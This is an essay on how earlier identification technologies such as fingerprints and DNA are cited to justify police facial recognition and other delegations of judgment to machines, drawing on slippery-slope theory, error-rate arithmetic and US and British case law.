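# Precedent chains in delegating judgment to machines, and whether early automation decides later debates

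## What is a precedent chain, and what exactly is delegated to the machine?

A precedent chain is a series of machine uses in which people defend each new use by citing an earlier one that the public already accepts. Police identification has a long chain, from fingerprints through DNA and number plates to faces. People now argue in much the same way for software that scores defendants, checks benefit claims, reads medical scans or picks military targets.

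Live facial recognition is the newest link in the police chain. A camera films a crowd, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, set out plans for a law on it in November 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) quoted supporters including Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who placed the technology "in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA". Basu had said nearly the same thing eleven months earlier, in the government news story *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics*. The accompanying reassurance in 2025 was that every use had "a police officer safety net", and in 2026 it was that "a real police officer" would make the final decision.

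The defence is therefore that the new tool belongs to a long-established and respected class of tools, and that the machine does not make the final decision. Each claim needs its own check, because a tool can have truly developed from fingerprinting and still take over a decision that people never left to fingerprint files.

The example raises two larger questions. The first is whether early automation decides later debates, so that a society that accepted fingerprint evidence in 1902 could hardly refuse face search a century later, or whether people argue each case afresh and merely cite a familiar comparison. Theories of how small steps add up give some support to both views. The second is whether bright lines, which are rules that forbid a use outright instead of weighing each case, have held.

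### Three kinds of precedent

"Precedent" means at least three things in these arguments, and they differ a good deal in force.

In the strict legal sense, a precedent is an earlier ruling that a court follows. Precedents can restrict as well as permit. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) gave what counsel told them was the first judgment on facial recognition anywhere. They quoted a British ruling on DNA that urged police to take full advantage of modern techniques, but also a European Court of Human Rights warning that a state pioneering such techniques "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". There are now also precedents on face search itself. London's police force won a legal challenge to its own use in 2026, as the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported, and other forces can now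 cite that ruling.

Basu offered a rhetorical precedent, in which an advocate cites a familiar tool to make a new one look ordinary. Nobody has to follow such a precedent, and the speaker chooses which resemblance to mention. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) traces a history from the 43,000 photographs that police had collected by 1872, through the first fingerprint conviction in 1902, to the first use of DNA in a criminal investigation in 1986. Yet the same document concedes that DNA and fingerprints come under specific statutory oversight and that police use of facial images does not, so the comparison lends facial images the reputation of the older methods without their rules.

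Practical precedent needs no advocate, because the database, staff and budget already exist and the next use draws on them. South Wales Police, the force in the Bridges case, built its watchlists mainly from custody photographs that it already held. Once a police force owns a tool, refusing it is harder. Funding can also come before legislation. The Home Office noted that its plans for legislation followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of facial recognition vans. This kind of precedent is probably the easiest to overlook, because nobody has to state it.

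A single new use can draw on all three. The planned British statute will also cover "similar technologies", and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says it will support the adoption of emerging ones. The consultation's examples included recognising people by their voice or their walk. A future defender of gait recognition could cite the statute, compare the tool to face search, and run it on existing cameras.

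### Four degrees of delegation

Basu's reassurance about the police officer concerns decision authority, the power to settle a case rather than just inform the person who settles it. People can delegate this authority to different degrees. Distinguishing four is enough for most purposes, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

| What the machine does | Everyday example | If the person does nothing |
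|---|---|---|
| Finds candidates | A search engine lists web pages | Nothing happens |
| Recommends | A spelling checker offers a correction | The word stays as typed |
| Decides unless a person objects | Autocorrect replaces the word | The replacement stands |
| Decides alone | An airbag inflates | The bag inflates anyway |

Police use two forms of face search that fall in different rows. Retrospective search compares a stored image, such as one from a doorbell camera, with a database and returns a list of candidates for an investigator to review. Live recognition sends an alert about one particular person in the street, which is formally a recommendation because an officer then decides whether to approach.

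The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself), traces scales of this sort to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Levels of driving automation came later, and levels for AI agents later still. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the whole tradition because a single line from human control to machine control implies that more automation must mean less human control, when a surgical robot can give a surgeon more of both. The objection is fair, and it limits the four degrees to measuring who settles the case, not how much work the machine does. A search through a hundred thousand photographs, for example, is heavily automated even if it only produces a list.

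Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a tool does not have to become more autonomous as it becomes more capable, because its developer can choose how independently it works. They describe one imaginary agent at different levels of autonomy, keeping the model, the tools and the request for a report on the economic effects of AI the same. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At a higher level, the agent makes the plan and consults the user about preferences. At the highest level, the user can only watch.

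If the level of delegation is a choice, each level needs its own justification, and a precedent from the level below supplies only part of it. When a machine finds candidates, an investigator loses a few minutes on a wrong one, and people accept the arrangement because of how the machine and the investigator perform together. When the machine's answer stands unless somebody objects, an error also stands unless a person notices it in time and has the power to reverse it. With no person involved, the results depend on the machine's own error rate, which may never have been measured at the earlier levels.

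Software that reliably finds candidates can still make mistakes when it has to decide on a match by itself. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), carried out for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, tested the product that London and South Wales police were using. In about 4,000 searches of a database of some 178,000 images, the software ranked the right person first every time, though the photographs were of cooperative test subjects and so easier to match than blurred video. To let the software decide, without human review, whether a person was in the database at all, the police would have needed a cut-off score. No cut-off would have accepted every true match and rejected every false one, because the highest score for two different people, leaving aside a pair of identical twins, was 0.653, and the correct match scored lower than that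 in thirteen of the searches.

A defender of precedent can reasonably reply that using a machine at a lower degree of delegation produces evidence for a higher one. If officers review ten thousand alerts and overrule three, that is a good argument for trusting the alerts only if the officers really examined them. Under nominal review, meaning human approval that exists on paper but rarely changes the machine's result, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, and the machine has already moved up to the next degree in the table without anyone deciding that it should.

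The arrangement in the bottom row is sometimes appropriate. Airbags deploy without human approval because a crash leaves no time for anyone to intervene, and Shneiderman adds that such devices need extensive testing and monitoring in use. This case for airbags does not depend on people having got used to seat belts.

### How a match works

Haddon-Cave and Swift describe the steps the software follows. It finds a face in the picture and turns its features into a set of numbers, called the template. It compares this template with those of the photographs on file and gives each pair a similarity score. A higher score means that the two images more probably show the same person, and the system reports a match when the score is above a threshold. The system can err by reporting somebody who is not on the list (a false alarm) or by giving a listed person a score that is too low to report (a missed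 match).

Retrospective search doesn't need a threshold, because it returns the highest scorers. In a test report, the US standards agency NIST (2021) calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". This distinction is close to the one between finding candidates and recommending. Fingerprint search has the same two errors, and NIST plots them against each other in the same way, so the family resemblance Basu describes is real to that extent.

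Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones. In Mansfield's live tests, a setting of 0.64 recognised 79% of the people it should have and produced no false matches. A setting of 0.56 raised recognition to 94%, but 1.15% of the passes by people not on the list set off a false match, and these fell disproportionately on Black subjects. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, and most systems let the user change it. Whoever picks the number therefore settles part of every later case before an officer sees an alert. The values are also specific to one product. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes the same laboratory's tests of a newer system, which used settings of 50, 55 and 63. A good result for that system is not evidence about another company's software.

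List size matters as much. According to NIST, most database searches compare the new face with every record in turn, so each record adds another chance of a false match. If each comparison has probability *p* of a false match, the chance of at least one in a list of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *N* times *p* while that product is small. Mansfield used this proportion to scale the results down to the size of police watchlists. At a threshold of 0.60, about 1 passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert with 10,000 people on the list, and about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people.

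The formula also shows why unlocking phones by face, which millions of people do, is no precedent for police use of face recognition with a watchlist of thousands. A phone compares each face with the one on file, and NIST suggests that it might reasonably let in 1 stranger in 10,000. At that error rate, if the comparisons are treated as independent, about 63% of innocent passers-by would match somebody on a watchlist of 10,000.

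### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly wrong alerts

Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 8. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it also flags about 5 of the other 49,990, so officers receive about 13 alerts, of which 8 are right. With a rate of 0.1%, the system still correctly ignores 99.9% of people who are not on the watchlist, but it wrongly flags about 50, so only 8 of about 58 alerts, or 14%, are right.

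Both rates are realistic. The judges in Bridges listed 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% as the usual targets, and Mansfield gives about 0.1% for earlier versions of the police software. Current practice in London is much better. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a July day at Oxford Circus when the cameras scanned an estimated 50,465 faces against a watchlist of 18,100 entries, with the threshold at 0.64. There were 12 alerts, and the force recorded none as false. Officers made 4 arrests and took no action in 7 cases. The log doesn't record missed matches. If the system caught 79% of the listed people who passed, the rate Mansfield measured at that threshold, about three more walked past without an alert.

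The arithmetic depends just as heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which laboratory tests can't determine. London's police force reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* in October 2025. The British Transport Police then tried live recognition at some of the capital's busiest stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. By September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, and Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One error in 330,000 is also 0.0003%, so by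 the measure police most like to quote, the station trial in June was as accurate as the street operation, even though its only alert was wrong.

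## How could an early step settle a later debate?

An early step can shape a later one without persuading anybody, as when South Wales Police drew its watchlists from custody photographs it already held. It can also change minds, escape notice, or make one side look like the winner. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh distinguishes these routes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that others will later adopt B, which you oppose.

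Under this definition, B need not follow logically from A or be certain to happen. Rizzo and Whitman (2003) likewise argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that one step makes the next more likely, though not necessarily highly likely. Even if a sensible person could draw a line between A and B, the people who decide on B may choose not to draw it there.

### Four slippery slopes

Volokh illustrates the cost-lowering slope with street cameras. Suppose that 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60% want cameras with both. Of those who want cameras of either kind, 30% think they cost too much. A proposal for plain cameras therefore gets 56% of the vote (14% plus 42%), and the town installs them. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. Money is no longer an objection, so 60% vote in favour.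 If the town had voted on the whole system at the start, only 42% would have supported it.

Nobody in this example changes their mind, yet the people who wanted plain cameras end up with a system they oppose. The slope depends on a large initial cost, a second use for the same equipment, and enough voters who object only to the expense. If just 45% had liked face recognition in principle, the second vote would have failed however cheap the software was. Volokh mentions that a government could block the slope by deliberately buying cameras that don't work with the next technology. It would be good evidence against this mechanism if towns without cameras adopted face recognition as readily as towns that had them.

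In an attitude-altering slope, the early step changes people's minds. Most people have no worked-out theory of police searches, so they treat existing law as evidence of what is reasonable. Volokh calls this shortcut the is-ought heuristic. If a parliament allows live facial recognition to find murder suspects, a voter who has never thought about the practice may conclude that it is sound and then see little wrong with using it to find shoplifters. Established practice might influence opinion in the same way. Some scholars think norms on autonomous weapons formed out of what armed forces were already doing.

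Volokh cites a survey experiment in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. He expects such effects mainly where people lack strong views, trust the lawmakers and find the subject complicated. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, how far people extend the inference also depends on what they think the law is for. Someone who sees the murder rule as an exception for the gravest crimes has no reason to extend it to shoplifting. If opinion on shoplifters did not change after parliament legislated on murderers, the mechanism would have failed in that case.

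People also let changes pass because each one seems too small to fight over. A watchlist might start with people wanted for violent crimes, then add people who have broken their bail conditions, and later people with unpaid fines. Voters have little time for such details, journalists would rather cover a new technology than another extension of an old one, and anyone who objects to a single new category risks seeming unreasonable. Volokh calls this a small-change tolerance slope. It works only if nobody adds up the steps, which is part of why Volokh defends advocacy groups that loudly oppose minor proposals. Small steps can also backfire. A government that wants to raise a tax from 20% to 40% may find one big fight easier than ten small ones. If a series of small extensions provoked as much opposition as one large one, that would be evidence against the mechanism.

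Political momentum depends on what politicians believe about each other's strength. They rarely know how many votes they will lose over an issue, so they look at who won last time. After London's police force defeated the legal challenge to its use of live facial recognition in 2026, a wavering politician could have concluded that the campaigners were weaker than they had seemed and backed the next proposal. For that to happen, the same camp has to be behind both proposals and the first result has to be informative, since politicians learn little from a victory that everybody expected.

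Political momentum can fade quickly. When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in May 1991, supporters said the gun lobby's hold on Congress was broken. That October, the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to a crime bill.

### Path dependence and the urn

Path dependence is the more general idea that early steps can decide an outcome because each step makes it easier to continue in the same direction. The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard its best-known example in 1985. Typists learned the layout, so employers bought machines to suit them, which gave the next typists a reason to learn it too. Another economist, Brian Arthur, modelled competing technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, and showed that small early accidents can decide which one dominates the market.

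The simplest model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles near some value. At the start, every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so red has a 50% chance of ending in the majority.

Suppose that the first draw is red, which leaves two red balls and one blue. The chance that the final share of red falls below any value *x* is now *x*². Setting *x* to ½ shows that a quarter of these urns still end up mostly blue, while red's chance of a majority has risen to 75%. If the second draw is also red, the formula becomes *x*³ and red's chance of a majority rises to 87.5%. Later draws matter much less, although the rule is the same at every draw. In an urn that has reached fifty balls of each colour, another red draw raises red's chance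 of a majority from 50% to only about 54%.

The urn has some obvious faults as a model of institutions. Officials can examine their options before they choose, whereas draws from the urn are random. Institutions also withdraw tools, but nobody removes balls from the urn. In 2021, for example, Meta announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the templates it used to identify people. One scandal or statute may outweigh a hundred small purchases. The model also treats red and blue as equally good, so it cannot represent a tool that spreads because it works better. This matters even for the keyboard, because the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed in 1990 that QWERTY had beaten a superior rival.

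Another difference, which I think matters most for precedent chains, is that people can dispute whether a new case is like the earlier ones, while the colour of a ball is never in dispute. When Neil Basu placed face recognition in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA, he was in effect arguing that it should count as the same kind of case.

### Ignorance, creep and drift

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), added the problem of ignorance. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, partly fits face search. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of the police software appeared in 2023, more than three years after the High Court's 2019 judgment in Bridges. Correcting the threshold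 by then still only meant changing a setting, but dismantling a large store of custody photographs would be much harder. The dilemma holds only if the harm is hard to foresee and the remedy gets more expensive over time, so an early trial that reveals the harm, or a cheap late fix, counts against it.

Function creep is the spread of a tool or database from its first purpose to others. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), reserves the term for changes that transform what a system properly does and that happen too imperceptibly for people to contest them in time. A new use that a legislature openly debates and approves is therefore not function creep. US Social Security numbers may be an example of it. Volokh recalls that they came with an assurance that they would not serve as national identity numbers, and that once the numbering system existed, other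 uses became tempting. Function creep results mostly from inattention and the low cost of reusing an existing system, so it is probably better understood as a result of the other mechanisms than as a separate one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift inside organisations in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers repeatedly found hot gas damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles kept coming back safely, so engineers and managers came to accept the damage as normal and judged later damage against that new standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

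An officer who checks face recognition alerts could drift in the same way. If most alerts are correct, a quick glance usually does no harm, and after a few months it is how people do the job. Researchers have modelled growing reliance on AI mathematically. The drift happens only if errors are rare or hard to see. A police force could test for it by mixing known false matches into the real alerts. If officers still caught them after a year, their review would not have become nominal.

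### The privacy nicks argument

The "privacy nicks" argument combines several of these mechanisms into a feedback loop. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, American courts have asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Such an intrusion counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, and the police generally need a warrant for it. These expectations therefore help set the limit on what the police may do. But people get used to being watched, so each new camera may lower their expectations and thereby weaken their legal protection against the next one.

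A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries little immediate risk. A "chop" is a large and sudden intrusion. Clearview AI's was a chop, and it caused an outcry when the company collected more than three billion photographs from the internet and let police forces search them by face. Apple's Face ID is at most a nick, because it keeps an encrypted record of the owner's face on the phone and gives Apple no database to search, but it accustoms people to having their faces scanned every day. Some summer camps use face recognition to sort photographs for parents. These parents expect staff to watch their children anyway, and they may then wonder why a school shouldn't use face recognition too.

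According to the argument, American privacy law misses nicks for three reasons. Courts look for a concrete injury, and a nick seldom causes one. They often treat people as having given up their privacy by clicking "agree" or walking down a public street. And they judge each intrusion separately, so nobody counts the total. Without a fixed limit, the law comes to permit whatever people have learned to tolerate. Supporters of the argument therefore want to ban some tools and practices outright and regulate how companies design the rest.

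The loop breaks if judges don't follow public expectations, and there is some evidence that they don't. In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) asked people how intrusive 15 police methods were, and found no significant correlation between the answers and the Supreme Court's rulings. In the published version (2025), they argue that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's. A weaker form of the loop could survive, because judges also own phones and walk past cameras, which could change their own expectations.

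### Does exposure raise acceptance?

The other premise of the nicks argument is that exposure lowers expectations. *Facial Recognition* (2020) cites earlier research with a related finding, that people are most likely to accept the technologies they know best. People repeat the idea more confidently than the evidence supports.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Riley v. California* provided one natural test. In June 2014, the justices decided unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Researchers surveyed 700 American adults about two weeks before the ruling, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 a year after that. On a five-point scale, the average expectation of privacy in such searches rose from 2.79 to 3.00 after the ruling, then fell back to 2.74 and 2.78 in the last two surveys. The rise occurred only among the 40% who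 said they had heard of the decision.

This is good evidence against a fast and lasting attitude-altering slope, at least from a court ruling. It is weaker evidence about exposure, because the respondents had heard about a rule rather than lived with a machine, and the rule gave them more protection. In the same surveys, the expectation of privacy from face recognition at a public sporting event fell from 2.67 to 2.47 over the two years, while answers about cameras in a park and satellite tracking of cars showed no significant change. The nicks argument predicts a slow decline like this one, but the drop was only a fifth of a point, and the surveys can't show whether familiarity caused it.

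Jacobi and Jaeger looked at a much longer period. They asked 118 American adults, recruited online, to rate the 15 police methods from 0 to 100 for intrusiveness, and compared the answers with ratings from 1993. Most scores rose, though they should have fallen if thirty years of surveillance had worn people down. For example, following a pedestrian in a police car went from 32.7 to 58.5, and reading bank records from 71.6 to 86.4. The only significant fall was for questioning somebody on the pavement for ten minutes, from 69.5 to 46.4. Police street stops had received enormous attention in the meantime, so people may have got used to the practice, or a court ruling may have changed their minds. Jacobi and Jaeger say they can't tell which. The sample was small, and different people gave the 1993 ratings.

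In an experiment, the same participants then read about police obtaining information stored by new technologies, and learned what share of the public supposedly thought it should be private. Figures of 51%, 74% and 89% all raised participants' own expectations of privacy compared with a figure of 23%, and by about the same amount. This suggests another way normalization could work. People may assume that others accept a tool because it is widely used, and they adjust their own views to what they think others believe.

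Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, analysed answers from 6,099 people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States who had heard of face recognition. Acceptance ranged from 67% in China to 38% in Germany. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises the results: experience with technology mattered less than whether people thought face recognition was useful, reliable and good for security. These are correlations, and they may understate the effect of exposure. If using a tool convinces people that it is useful, an analysis that treats perceived usefulness as a separate factor will miss part of the effect of using it.

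Public acceptance of one use doesn't easily extend to every new one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that more than 80% of respondents supported technology for assessing risk in emergencies such as hurricanes. Support was below 45% for predicting whether somebody would commit a violent crime, and 36% for immigration offences.

A better test would track opinion before and after a machine arrives, in places that get it and places that don't. Ditton, in *Crime and the City*, used this design for street cameras in Glasgow, comparing visitors to the city centre with visitors to two control locations. The study was mainly about fear of crime, but it found majority support for the cameras, even though recorded crime rose after they were installed. Researchers have often not tested how opinion changes with newer tools. During the pandemic, *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies*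 left to future research whether people's concerns would soften as they got used to tracking.

### Could something else explain the sequence?

The philosopher Wibren van der Burg, whom Volokh quotes, objected to slippery slope arguments on the grounds that a democracy able to stop today should trust itself to stop tomorrow. Volokh replies that "we" are different people at each stage, so the majority may still be able to refuse the later step but no longer want to. This gives people who like plain cameras but dislike face recognition a good reason to worry about the first vote. It is a weaker complaint on behalf of society as a whole, because in Volokh's example 60% of voters liked face recognition all along, and the early step only removed their reason for not buying it.

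A more damaging objection is that the steps may have a common cause. Police forces may have adopted fingerprints, DNA and face search one after another because each helped to identify suspects, or because computing got cheaper and the public worried about crime. The sequence would then look just like a precedent chain, even though no step affected the next. Volokh left out detailed case studies because it is so hard to know whether a later step would have happened without the earlier one.

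Some observations could separate the two explanations:

| Observation | If the early step mattered | If a common cause did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Similar towns, only some of which have cameras | Towns with cameras adopt face recognition sooner | Both groups adopt it at about the same rate |
| A scandal discredits the older tool | Support for the newer tool falls too | The newer tool keeps its support if it still works |
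| Pollsters remind a random half of respondents about fingerprints before asking about face search | The reminded half is more favourable | The two halves give similar answers |

A town that bought cameras early may have been keener on surveillance to begin with, which complicates the comparison of towns. The comparison would be more convincing if chance had decided which towns got cameras, as when a grant scheme picks winners by lot. Even then, a difference between the towns could come from cheaper equipment without any change in opinion. The polling experiment isolates persuasion, but a small shift in survey answers might not change a real decision.

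For most of the history of police identification, nobody ran such tests, so the best evidence is the order of events. If officials or judges had serious doubts about a new tool, and comparing it with an older one helped resolve them before they decided, the precedent probably had some influence. If they had already bought the equipment and mentioned fingerprints only afterwards, the comparison helped them defend the decision but can't have caused it.

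## How did DNA databases inherit the standing of fingerprints?

Court rulings are a good place to look for a precedent's influence because judges have to give reasons and name the cases they rely on. The American rulings on DNA databases trace back to a 1932 fingerprint case, which itself traces back to police photographs and a now largely forgotten system of body measurement.

### From photographs to fingerprints

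New York's police opened a "rogues' gallery" of criminals' photographs in 1857. Philadelphia's force later had a cabinet that could hold two thousand photographs, according to Logan's *Policing Identity*. But finding one face among so many was slow, and a man could change his appearance by growing a beard.

In 1882 the Paris police adopted a better way of filing prisoners' records, devised by Alphonse Bertillon, one of their clerks. Clerks measured each prisoner's height, reach, head, ear, foot and fingers. They filed the card by head length (small, medium or large), then by head breadth, then by the middle finger, and so on. Five measurements with three sizes each make 3⁵, or 243, groups. If the groups were equal in size, a clerk with 100,000 cards would have to look through only about 400. Police used the cards mainly to learn whether they already knew a prisoner under another name. The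 cards seldom solved a crime, because police could rarely get a culprit's body measurements from the scene.

In the United States, fingerprints replaced Bertillon's body measurements between about 1910 and the 1930s. A boy's measurements changed as he grew, but his fingerprints did not, and clerks could take prints faster and with less training. Boston's police, explaining their switch in 1910, wrote that there were "no inaccuracies" because the fingers record themselves. That was a fair claim about inking ten clean fingers at a desk, but it was no evidence that examiners could do the much harder task of matching a smudge from a window frame.

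In 1911 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction that rested partly on fingerprints. Above the Law's *Prints Finger The Guilty* (2014) quotes the ruling, in which the judges justified admitting fingerprint evidence on the grounds that the method had a scientific basis and was already in "general and common use".

Judges were less sure that police could take fingerprints from people awaiting trial. In 1907 a New York judge called the practice "a gross outrage". Logan argues that early courts often restricted it. Kaye (2013) disagrees in *A Fourth Amendment Theory for Arrestee DNA and Other Biometric Databases*. Kaye reviewed the most significant appeal rulings from 1900 to 1932 and found that courts usually sided with the police, though even by this count the matter was in dispute.

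Prohibition agents arrested Mortimer Kelly for selling them a quart of gin, and said they would take his fingerprints by force if he refused. The trial judge ordered the government to return the prints because no statute allowed agents to take them and the procedure was an "unnecessary indignity". Hand (1932), in *United States v. Kelly*, reversed the order on appeal. Hand wrote that fingerprinting seemed to be "no more than an extension of methods of identification long used" on people under arrest.

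The comparison with Bertillon's measurements helped Hand because no statute authorized the fingerprinting, and earlier rulings, such as Maryland's, had let police photograph and measure prisoners without one. But Hand also had reasons that did not depend on the comparison. Fingerprinting barely touched the body, cities had grown too large for police to know criminals by sight, and the Prohibition law required prosecutors to cite a defendant's earlier convictions.

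Later judges quoted Hand's sentence about extension more readily than the safeguard at the end of his opinion, which required federal officials to destroy or return the records of anyone acquitted. Hand also rested the ruling on a general right to use fingerprints to "identify criminals" and to detect crime. In 1932 the difference between these two purposes hardly mattered, because searching millions of cards for one stray print was close to impossible.

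### The machine and the examiner

The FBI's fingerprint collection began in 1924 with 810,188 records and covered about fifteen million people by the early 1960s, according to Kaye. Clerks sorted the cards by patterns of loops, whorls and arches. This worked well when they had prints from all ten fingers, but a crime scene usually yields only part of one print.

Automated fingerprint search arrived in the 1970s and spread quickly in the 1990s. The software records the points where a print's ridges end or fork, then scores each print on file by how well its points fit them. In July 1999 the FBI launched a national system, IAFIS. Before that, processing a single submission could take weeks or months. For a print from a crime scene, the system returns a short list of candidates. An examiner then compares the prints side by side and declares a match, an exclusion or no conclusion, so the machine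 works at the lowest degree of delegation.

Brandon Mayfield's case shows that having examiners check the candidates from a database search can fail to prevent a false match. After bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI a print from a bag of detonators. The FBI's search returned twenty candidates, and Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two colleagues and an independent court-appointed expert agreed. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks in May, although the Spanish police had doubted the match since April. The FBI withdrew its identification after the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man.

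The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had let details of Mayfield's own prints influence what they saw in the blurred one. The colleagues who checked the match knew the first examiner's answer, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The size of the database also contributed to the error, as it does in face search, because among tens of millions of people, somebody is likely to have a very similar print.

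The historian Simon Cole had already questioned whether fingerprinting deserved its reputation. In *Suspect Identities* (2001), he argued that examiners won their authority largely by agreeing with each other and claiming certainty, while nobody measured how often they were wrong. Such doubts briefly persuaded the federal judge in *United States v. Llera Plaza*, who was asked to keep the FBI's examiners out of a trial for murder and drug offences. The judge ruled in January 2002 that they could not tell the jury that two prints matched, but reversed this in March, two years before Mayfield's arrest, having seen no evidence that they made too many errors (Pollak, 2002).

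Fingerprint matching had no large test until 2011, when Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave pairs of prints to 169 examiners. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people about 0.1% of the time and missed 7.5% of the true matches. The method is good, but courts had trusted it for a century without knowing how accurate it was.

### DNA takes the name

Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, discovered in 1984 that certain repeated stretches of DNA vary enough to tell almost any two people apart. He and his colleagues published the finding in 1985 and called the pattern a genetic "fingerprint". The name described the technique well, but it also lent an untried method the reputation of one that juries already trusted. The technique was first used in a criminal investigation in 1986, when it cleared a teenager who had confessed to a murder. Police caught the real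 killer the following year.

The method has changed since then. Kennedy (2013), in *Maryland v. King*, the leading US Supreme Court case, describes the version American police then used. A laboratory looks at 13 places where a short DNA sequence repeats and counts the repeats. Everyone has two counts at each place, one from each parent, so a profile is a string of numbers. The chance that an unrelated person has the same profile is about 1 in 100 trillion. If one person in twelve has the same pair of counts at any one place, and the places vary independently, the chance of a match at all 13 is 1 in 12¹³, or about 1 in 107 trillion.

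DNA came with a published estimate of how often two people would match by chance, which fingerprints had never had. The estimate assumes a clean and complete sample and doesn't account for errors such as a mislabelled tube. By 2009, "DNA fingerprinting" had stronger scientific support than the method it was named after. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded that year that DNA analysis was the only forensic method that researchers had rigorously shown could link a trace to one person with a high degree of certainty.

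Meanwhile, American states expanded their databases from convicted sex offenders to all convicted felons and then to people under arrest. Kaye quotes an early arrest law, passed in Louisiana in the late 1990s, which required officers to take the DNA sample "at the same time" as the fingerprints. This is a clear example of practical precedent. By November 2012 the national database held about 10 million profiles from offenders and 1.3 million from people under arrest.

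The growth of DNA databases looks like Volokh's small-change tolerance, with each law adding one more group to an existing list. It doesn't count as function creep in Koops's sense, because legislators passed these laws openly.

### Maryland v. King

Police in Maryland arrested Alonzo King in April 2009 for threatening a group of people with a shotgun, and swabbed the inside of his cheek. In August the national database matched his DNA to a sample from an unsolved rape in 2003. A court convicted King of the rape and sentenced him to life in prison. The rule on arrests mattered because, as Murphy points out in *License, Registration, Cheek Swab*, King's shotgun case ended in a conviction for a minor assault that would not by itself have put him in the database.

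Maryland's highest court threw out the rape conviction, holding that the swab was an unreasonable search. The US Supreme Court restored it in 2013 by five votes to four.

Kennedy's opinion for the majority begins with booking, the routine of recording a prisoner's details at the police station. Officers with good grounds for an arrest may search, photograph and fingerprint the prisoner, because they have to know whom they are holding. Kennedy then widens identity to include a person's past. Jailers need to know whether a prisoner is dangerous, and so does a judge before granting bail. He cites Timothy McVeigh, whom a state trooper stopped for driving without a licence plate hours after the Oklahoma City bombing. On this view, matching a prisoner to an old crime is part of identifying him.

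The opinion then traces the history from police photographs to Bertillon's measurements to fingerprints, and twice quotes Hand's sentence describing fingerprinting as an extension of older methods. Kennedy writes that "the only difference" between DNA analysis and the accepted use of fingerprint databases is DNA's "unparalleled accuracy". The opinion also says courts had "no trouble" accepting fingerprinting as part of an arrest, which is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's order to return Kelly's prints.

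King's lawyers objected that DNA testing was too slow to be the modern equivalent of a fingerprint. Kennedy replied that fast fingerprint searches were recent too. The FBI's national system dated only from July 1999, and fingerprinting had been constitutional for generations before that. This is a good answer to the objection as King's lawyers put it, because a slow way of identifying people is still a way of identifying them. But the delay was also evidence of what Maryland wanted the DNA for, which Kennedy's reply doesn't address.

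Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Maryland v. King* with three colleagues, based much of his argument on the timing of the DNA test. State law barred the laboratory from testing the sample before King's first court appearance. The sample reached the state police laboratory two weeks after the arrest and sat in storage until late June. The match came nearly four months after the arrest, when a court had already set bail, so jailers had not relied on DNA to learn whom they were holding.

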